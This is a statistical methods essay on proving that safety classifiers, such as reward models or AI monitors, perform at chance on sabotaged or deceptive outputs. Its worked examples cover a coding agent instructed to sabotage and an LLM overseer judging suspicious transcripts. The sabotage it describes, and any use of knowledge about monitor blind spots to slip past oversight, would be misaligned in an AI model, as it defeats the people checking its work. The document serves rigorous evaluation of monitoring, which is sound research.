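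*Asymptotic Distribution-Free Independence Test for High Dimension Data* (Cai, Lei and Roeder, 2021) proves that the best-possible AUROC exceeds 0.5 by between a quarter and a half of a distance that is twice the usual TV. On the usual scale, the range is TV/2 to TV. Chen and Lei repeat the result without giving the scale, so a reader who assumed the usual one would wrongly conclude that the AUROC can't exceed 0.5 + TV/2. In the three-output example, TV is 0.1, which would limit the AUROC to 0.55, but the AUROC is 0.56.

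### Why samples alone cannot give an upper bound

Suppose each output is a list of ten numbers from 0 to 999, so there are 10³⁰ possible lists. Someone secretly colours half of them red, at random. Negatives are random lists of any colour, and positives are random red lists. The TV between the two classes is 0.5, and anyone who knows the colouring can separate them with an AUROC of 0.75. Given 20 outputs from the same source, they could identify the source almost perfectly, since a negative source would produce 20 red lists only about once in a million tries.

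Someone who doesn't know the colouring can learn nothing about it from a feasible sample. With a million outputs from each class, the chance that any list appears twice is less than one in 10¹⁷. Without a repeat, the sample from each class is just a million different random lists, exactly as it would be if there were no colouring and the classes were identical. No classifier trained on these samples could do better than chance on new lists, and no statistical method could tell a TV of 0.5 from a TV of 0.

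*Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) proves a general version for continuous data, such as measurements that never repeat exactly. If a method gives a valid 95% upper confidence bound on TV whatever the distributions are, it must return the useless value 1 at least 95% of the time, even when the two distributions are identical. It does no better than a method that ignores the data and returns the value 1 in 95% of studies and 0 in the rest.

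Their proof starts with a list of N values drawn from the positives' distribution. Suppose the positives actually come from this list, with each value equally likely. The negatives are continuous, so they have zero probability of matching any value on the list, and the TV between the list and the negatives is exactly 1. A valid method must therefore report 1 at least 95% of the time when n positives come from the list. But those n draws look just like draws from the original distribution unless a value repeats, and the chance of that is at most n(n − 1)/(2N). For 1,000 draws from a list of a billion, it is at most 0.05%. A longer list makes this chance as small as we like, so the method must also report 1 at least 95% of the time on the original data. The result holds for any sample size, even when each output is a single number.

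Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, found the same asymmetry for other properties of a distribution. For example, a sample can show with 95% confidence that a distribution has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three, because another peak may be too narrow for the sample to reveal. Donoho's method takes the lowest value of the property among all distributions close enough to the data to be plausible. Any set of outputs likewise provides a lower bound on TV, and *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) constructs such bounds from classifiers.

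Text is discrete, with only finitely many outputs of a given length, so an upper bound is possible in principle. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of samples needed when there are n possible outputs. Telling identical distributions from clearly different ones takes on the order of n^(2/3) samples in the worst case. An equivalence claim has to allow for small differences, and telling slightly different distributions from ones that differ twice as much takes about n/log n samples. For the lists of ten numbers, the two figures are roughly 10²⁰ and 10²⁸ samples.

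The number of samples needed is manageable when few outputs are possible. For a yes-or-no answer, the total variation distance (TV) is the difference between the two classes' rates of answering "yes". Ferrara's tight bound on yes-or-no introspection reports therefore covers every classifier whose only input is a readable answer.

### Computing the probability ratio

Researchers can avoid the problem if they have probabilities as well as samples. They can compute these when the classes are defined by which model or prompt produced the text and the token probabilities are available. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Computing this product for each class gives p(x) and q(x), and the best possible classifier uses their ratio.

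An equivalence test on this ratio covers every classifier. Only the upper test is necessary, because the best-possible AUROC cannot be below 0.5. If the prompts made no difference to the ranking, about 412 outputs per prompt would give 80% power at a margin of 0.05. A margin of 0.001 would need about a million outputs per prompt, but that may still be affordable if the outputs are short, because researchers can generate positives on demand.

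They can also estimate TV directly. Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014), in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, studied algorithms that can both draw samples and look up their probabilities. TV equals the average, over random positives, of

max(0, 1 − q(x)/p(x))

In the three-output example, this value is 0.2 for A and 0 for B and C. A makes up half of the positives, so the average is 0.1. Because each value lies between 0 and 1, about 15,000 positives are enough for a 95% upper bound no more than 0.01 above the estimate, however many outputs are possible. Without the probabilities, computing such a bound would be infeasible for long answers.

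Mistakes in the ratio are dangerous because no other score has a higher AUROC, so an error can make the classes look more alike than they are. The probabilities must match how the text was produced, including the temperature (which controls how randomly tokens are chosen) and any rule that excludes unlikely tokens. If researchers apply the same filter to both classes, the ratio changes only by a constant factor. This doesn't change the AUROC, but the formula for TV needs a correction.

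Small errors in token probabilities also multiply over a long answer. Canonne and Rubinfeld's method tolerates relative errors of about a quarter of the target accuracy, so estimating TV to within 0.04 requires probabilities correct to about 1%. If all the errors go in the same direction, a 500-token answer allows an error of only 0.002% per token.

Two identities that Cai and colleagues use in their proof can help catch mistakes in the calculation. If the probabilities are right and every positive output is also possible among the negatives, the ratio p(x)/q(x) averages exactly 1 over the negatives. Under the same conditions, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 plus a quarter of the average absolute difference between the ratios of two random negatives. In the three-output example, that average difference is 0.24, which again gives an AUROC of 0.56. A clear mismatch in a large sample means the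 calculation is wrong, although a few very large ratios can make both averages unstable.

The method does not work for every claim. "Sabotaged" and "honest" are judgments about outputs, and no model gives the probability of a text among all sabotaged ones. If a hidden instruction could have many wordings, researchers have to average the probabilities over all of them, weighting each wording by how likely it is. If a model reasons privately before answering, the probability of its visible answer is an average over every line of reasoning it might have written. Researchers can compute the ratio for the reasoning and answer together, which gives an upper bound on the TV for the answer alone, but it may be far too high to be useful.

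### Limiting the claim to certain classifiers

When researchers cannot obtain the ratio, they can name the classifiers that their claim covers. Chen and Lei describe *outcome indistinguishability*, a definition from research on algorithmic fairness. It requires every distinguisher in a stated family to flag real and model-generated outcomes at rates that differ by no more than a set tolerance.

Testing a large family of classifiers takes little extra data if researchers fix all its members beforehand. Suppose they want to claim that none of 1,000 prompts makes a particular language model a useful judge. They test every prompt and make the claim, which covers only those prompts, if all of them pass. If all the prompts are truly at chance, about 960 positives and plentiful negatives give at least an 80% chance that they all pass at a margin of 0.05, compared with 286 positives for a single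 prompt.

Infinite families of classifiers, such as all linear probes on a model's activations, are harder to assess because researchers can't test each member separately, and a result for one trained probe doesn't cover the rest.

In 2020, Xu and colleagues proposed *usable information* as a measure of what a limited family of predictors can extract. It is the amount by which seeing an output improves the average log-loss of the family's best predictor. An encrypted message may contain everything about its sender's intentions and still have no usable information for a family that can't decrypt it. Estimating usable information requires finding the family's best predictor, so a poor search will make the estimate too low.

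Another option is to limit how finely a classifier can distinguish between outputs. Hore and Barber's *blurred TV* is the TV between the classes after adding the same kind of random noise to both. It has an upper confidence bound that requires no assumptions about the distributions. The bound is the blurred TV between the two samples plus an allowance, which is 0.055 for 1,000 outputs per class at 95% confidence.

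Blurring works poorly when the data vary in many directions. In a simulation with 20 dimensions and 200 samples per class, the measured distance was nearly the same for identical and different distributions, unless most of the variation lay along one direction. Activations with thousands of dimensions would probably need so much noise that the bound would be uninformative. Blurring is also a poor description of how a language model reads, because the model receives the exact tokens. The noise would hide a difference like the red colouring, but anyone who knew the rule could still use it to tell the classes apart.

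### Proofs from how the outputs were made

Sometimes researchers can prove that classes are alike without testing any classifier. If a coin toss decides whether a robot episode is clean or a sham, and the launch time doesn't depend on the toss, launch times have the same distribution in both classes. No classifier can therefore beat chance using the launch time alone. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the record, which the sham intervention may have changed.

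Cryptography supports a different claim, *computational indistinguishability*. It means that no algorithm with a feasible running time can beat chance by more than a negligible amount, even if the TV is large. A cryptographic watermark, a hidden mark that identifies text from a particular model, can have this property. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose its tokens. The watermark replaces them with numbers from a pseudorandom function, a formula whose results look random to anyone without its secret key. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the text follows them.

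The proof that nobody without the key can detect the watermark works by contradiction. If a fast classifier could separate watermarked text from ordinary text, anyone could test whether numbers were truly random or came from the pseudorandom function by using them to generate text and running the classifier on it. That would break the function, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof depends on this belief being correct, the key staying secret, and the system never reusing the same pseudorandom numbers.

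With unlimited computing power, someone could try every key and recognise long watermarked texts almost with certainty, so the TV is close to 1. The best possible classifier exists, but nobody can run it. This is a practical version of the secret colouring. Feasible classifiers fail because someone designed the text to defeat them. Sabotaged or deceptive outputs usually aren't designed this way, so researchers whose classifiers perform at chance on them can't use this proof to rule out a better classifier.

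## A complete test worked through, and how to judge a published claim

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent over nine rounds. In each round, the developer generates two solutions to each task, keeps the one a reward model scores higher, and trains the agent on the kept solutions. An evaluator suspects that the reward model cannot distinguish sabotaged code from honest code. If so, the selection would neither remove sabotage nor spread it.

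### The plan

The evaluator writes the plan before anyone sees a score next to its label.

**Claim.** With the developer's prompt format, the reward model has an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.54 for separating code the agent wrote when instructed to sabotage from code it wrote without that instruction. The score is the negated reward, so a high score means likely sabotage.

The equivalence margin is 0.04 on either side of an AUROC of 0.5. At 0.46, the reward model ranks sabotage higher slightly more often than not, and the odds of a rare kind of sabotage grow by 8% per round. They double in nine rounds, which is the largest increase the developer has said it can accept. At 0.54, the odds would fall by about half over the same nine rounds, which would make the reward model useful as a filter.

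**Sample.** For planning, the evaluator assumes that the true AUROC is 0.51 and that scores for sabotaged code are 1.5 times as spread out as scores for honest code. With 900 sabotaged and 9,000 honest solutions, the test has 81% power, or 91% if the spreads are equal. Each solution comes from a different task, and the evaluator randomly chooses which tasks get the sabotage instruction. Reviewers check 200 of the sabotaged solutions. If they find no labeling mistakes, the share of false positives is probably below 1.5%, which would shrink the margin by less than 0.001.

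**Classifiers.** The claim covers one reward model, so the evaluator tests only that one. A fine-tuned language model might separate the same code easily, but that would not affect which solutions the developer keeps.

**Analysis.** The evaluator uses DeLong's method and declares equivalence if the 90% interval lies between 0.46 and 0.54.

**Positive control.** In a pilot, the reward model had an AUROC of 0.90 on blatant sabotage, such as code that deletes the user's files. The evaluator mixes 90 new blatant examples with 810 extra honest solutions and labels them all sabotaged. The mixture's expected AUROC is 0.54, the edge of the margin. The reward model scores these solutions unmarked and in random order with the rest. The control passes if the 95% interval for the mixture's AUROC lies above 0.5, which should happen about 97% of the time.

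For the tail check, the evaluator sets the threshold at the 110th highest score among the 9,000 honest solutions, so that the true false-positive rate is very likely at least 1%. The upper bound on the share of sabotage caught at that threshold must be below 3%, which allows up to 16 catches out of 900. A reward model at chance should stay within that limit more than nine times in ten.

**Stopping rule.** The evaluator checks the results once, at the halfway point, and stops if the estimate is outside the margin. The evaluator can declare equivalence only at the end, but can declare a departure larger than the margin at either point. Declaring a departure therefore requires the stricter 95% interval to lie entirely outside the margin.

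The plan then stays fixed. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) likewise advises against changing a drug trial's analysis plan after learning which patients received which treatment.

### Three possible results

The table shows three ways the study could turn out.

| | Pass | Fail | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged and honest solutions scored | 900 and 9,000 | 450 and 4,500 | 900 and 9,000 |
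| AUROC | 0.512 | 0.425 | 0.522 |
| Standard error | 0.0105 | 0.0142 | 0.0119 |
| Interval for the decision | 0.495 to 0.529 (90%) | 0.397 to 0.453 (95%) | 0.502 to 0.542 (90%) |
| Control AUROC (95% interval) | 0.543 (0.522 to 0.564) | not needed | 0.538 (0.517 to 0.559) |
| Sabotaged solutions caught in the tail check | 12 of 900 | not needed | 14 of 900 |

In the first study, the interval fits inside the margin, the control passes, and the upper bound on the share of sabotage caught is 2.3%. The evaluator can write:

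> On code from an agent instructed to sabotage, the reward model's AUROC was 0.512. The 90% interval, 0.495 to 0.529, was within our preset margin of 0.04 around chance. At a 1% false-positive rate, the model caught less than 3% of the sabotage.

Given this interval, nine rounds of selection during training would multiply the odds of sabotage by a factor between 0.58 and 1.09, if the reward model's preference stayed the same.

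The second study stops halfway. Its interval lies entirely below 0.46, so the reward model can tell the two kinds of code apart and prefers the wrong one. The evaluator therefore doesn't need the positive control. The conclusion is:

The reward model scored sabotaged code higher than honest code in about 57% of pairs, which differs from chance by more than our margin of 0.04.

At that rate, nine rounds would multiply the odds of sabotage by about 3.5.

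The third study is the hardest to report honestly, because its estimate is well inside the margin and an ordinary test finds no significant difference from 0.5 (p = 0.06). But the interval ends at 0.542. The evaluator can write only this:

> The study did not establish whether the reward model's AUROC is within 0.04 of chance, and the data are compatible with values from 0.502 to 0.542.

The evaluator may add that the data support a margin of 0.042, as long as the report doesn't present this as a pass. Scoring a few hundred more solutions and testing again would raise the test's error rate, since the plan allowed for only one equivalence test. A new study would need about 2,400 sabotaged solutions for 80% power if the true AUROC were 0.522 and the scores had the same unequal spread.

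The checks can also limit what the evaluator can claim even when the confidence interval falls within the equivalence margin. If the reward model had caught 36 of the 900 sabotaged solutions in the tail check, the evaluator could still say that the model's average ranking was near chance, but not that the model was unable to tell sabotage from honest code. If a control had failed, the evaluator could not have claimed chance performance at all.

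### Several classifiers at once

Suppose the developer has five reward models and the evaluator wants to claim that all five are at chance. Each must pass its own equivalence test at the usual 5% level, with no correction for multiple tests. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) applied the method to drug equivalence.

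The drawback is lower power. The table continues the example, with a true AUROC of 0.51 for every reward model, equal spreads and ten honest solutions per sabotaged one.

| Reward models | Chance that all pass with 900 sabotaged solutions | Sabotaged solutions for an 80% chance that all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 640 |
| 2 | 82% | 860 |
| 5 | 61% | 1,150 |
| 10 | 38% | 1,360 |
| 20 | 14% | 1,570 |

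These figures are for independent results. Reward models that score the same code tend to pass or fail together, so the real chances are usually somewhat higher.

Compensating by testing each reward model at a looser level, such as 7%, would weaken the evidence for each one. The FDA rejects this approach for the same reason when a drug must succeed on two outcomes. If four reward models are clearly at chance and the fifth is at the edge of the margin, the chance of a false claim is close to whatever level the evaluator uses for the fifth.

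A pooled result can't replace the separate tests either. Ferrara's tight bound on introspection reports came from two language models. In a smaller comparison of all eight models, the pooled separation d′ was 0.0000 over 508 pairs, but Gemma-2-9B-IT had a d′ of 0.531 over 88 pairs, and two other models had negative values of similar size. Ferrara sensibly bases no claim on samples this small, but samples this small also can't show that each model is at chance. The paper's statement that none of the eight did better than chance is therefore much better supported for some models than for others.

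Alternatively, the evaluator can use one dataset to pick the classifier furthest from 0.5 in either direction, then test only that one on another dataset. With five reward models, the evaluator could use 300 sabotaged solutions to choose one and another 640 to test it, for a total of 940, compared with 1,150 for testing all five.

The resulting claim is weaker, because the first dataset may not identify the strongest reward model. If four of the models have a true AUROC of 0.50 and the fifth has 0.56, the fifth scores highest about 95% of the time with 300 sabotaged solutions, but only about half the time with 50. The report should say that the reward model that looked strongest on the first dataset was at chance on the second, and give the size of both datasets.

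The error to look for is the opposite choice, trying several classifiers and reporting the one closest to 0.5. If the true performance of ten independent classifiers is exactly at the edge of the margin, each has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. This error can be hard to spot when the classifiers are variations on one method. For example, a paper may report a probe on one of a model's 32 layers, or a judge with one of a dozen prompts, without mentioning the others. Selecting one classifier is harmless if researchers do it before seeing the results, or if they test the selected classifier on new data and limit the claim to it.

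### Reconstructing an interval from a published paper

Many papers describe an AUROC as near chance without giving a confidence interval. Readers can usually reconstruct one from the AUROC and the number of outputs in each class.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) studied when an AI overseer should hand a decision to a person. In one part, GPT-5-mini read 306 transcripts and judged whether the AI assistant in each was behaving suspiciously. Its majority verdict over repeated answers was correct 76.8% of the time, while always answering "suspicious" would have scored 66%. The researchers wanted to send people the verdicts most likely to be wrong, so they tested whether the model's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

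They tried 39 ways of measuring confidence and report that all had an AUROC of about 0.50. The ten highest ranged from 0.507 to 0.523. The paper calls this "statistically indistinguishable from random" and says that confidence carries "zero discriminative signal" on these tasks. It gives no interval or margin for these AUROCs.

The classes here are right and wrong verdicts, not deceptive and honest transcripts. An accuracy of 76.8% on 306 transcripts means 235 right verdicts and 71 wrong ones. The variance formula for identical distributions then gives

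standard error = √(307 / (12 × 71 × 235)) = 0.039

For an AUROC of 0.50, the 90% interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.56, which is so wide that no estimate from this sample could have shown equivalence at a margin of 0.05. At the same error rate, reaching 80% power would take about 1,600 transcripts, including about 370 with wrong verdicts.

This reconstruction rests on several assumptions:

- **Every transcript had a usable score.** One measure, the majority-vote confidence, was available for all 306 transcripts. Its AUROC was 0.509, which gives an interval of 0.445 to 0.573. The other measures in the top ten depend on individual answers, which Xu and colleagues had for only 30 of the transcripts. Thirty transcripts would contain about seven wrong verdicts, and the interval would extend about 0.21 on either side. If the other 276 transcripts instead shared a default value, over 80% of pairs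 would be tied, which would pull the AUROC towards 0.5 whatever the confidence was worth.
- **Few scores were tied.** If 80% of the transcripts had the same confidence, the standard error would be about 0.027, and an AUROC of 0.50 would pass at a margin of 0.05. But an AUROC from such coarse scores would say little about the model's underlying confidence.
- **Right and wrong verdicts had similar distributions of confidence.** Whatever the distributions, the standard error cannot exceed about 0.059 near chance, which would give an interval of 0.40 to 0.60.
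- **The transcripts were independent.** They came from three datasets, and transcripts of the same task may resemble each other, which would probably widen the interval.

Pooling the three datasets could also hide a real difference in confidence between right and wrong verdicts. One dataset, SHADE-Arena, supplied 43 of the 71 wrong verdicts but only 63 of the 235 right ones. Suppose confidence separated right from wrong verdicts with an AUROC of 0.60 within each dataset, but was one standard deviation higher on SHADE-Arena than on the others. The pooled AUROC would then be 0.50. Calibrating confidence separately for each dataset could remove that shift, so the pooled figure doesn't support the paper's conclusion that no adjustment after the fact could help.

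The data do support the weaker claim that the majority-vote confidence is a poor guide to errors on these questions. Its AUROC was 0.804 on a broader set of 191 questions, so the drop to 0.509 is far larger than sampling error would explain. Even if the true AUROC were 0.573, the upper end of the interval, a threshold that sent 10% of the right verdicts to people would catch only about 15% of the wrong ones, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread. A developer who needs the confidence score to find most of the errors can reject it on this evidence, even though the study hasn't shown that it performs at chance.

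When a paper gives a 95% interval but no class sizes, readers can divide the interval's width by 3.92 to get the standard error, then go 1.645 standard errors to each side of the estimate to get a 90% interval. This works well when the 95% interval is roughly symmetric. If the researchers calculated the 95% interval wrongly, for example by treating ten answers to one prompt as independent, the 90% interval will be wrong too.

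### What a report should state

Sometimes even a rough reconstruction is impossible. In Singh's audit of claims about compressed language models, five of the 16 eligible claims came with too little information for a numerical check, and none came with item-by-item outputs for the tasks it relied on.

Singh compares two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 maths problems. A typical report would give only their accuracies, which differed by 0.58 percentage points. Singh's fuller report uses the same experiment to add that the two versions disagreed on 17.66% of the problems, and that showing equivalence within two percentage points would take about 2,730 problems. Like a difference in accuracy, an AUROC can hide opposing differences, so a claim of chance performance needs similar detail.

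A report that a safety classifier performs at chance should state:

1. Which classifier the claim covers, with its prompt or training data, and which outputs.
2. The equivalence margin, the reason for it, and whether the researchers set it before seeing the results.
3. The number of positives and negatives, where they came from, how accurate the labels are, and how many outputs share a prompt or source.
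4. The AUROC with its 90% interval and the method used to compute it. Knopov and Shvai recommend giving the interval next to the margin, so that readers can see how the decision would change with a different margin.
5. The share of tied pairs, and how many outputs in each class had no usable score.
6. The AUROC for each source or kind of behaviour, as well as overall.
7. The result of a positive control, including the weakest signal it detected.
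8. The share of positives caught at a stated low false-positive rate, with an upper bound.
9. Every classifier the researchers tried, and how they chose the ones they report.
10. How often they looked at the data, and any change to the plan.
11. Where readers can find the score and label of each output, so that they can test a margin of their own.
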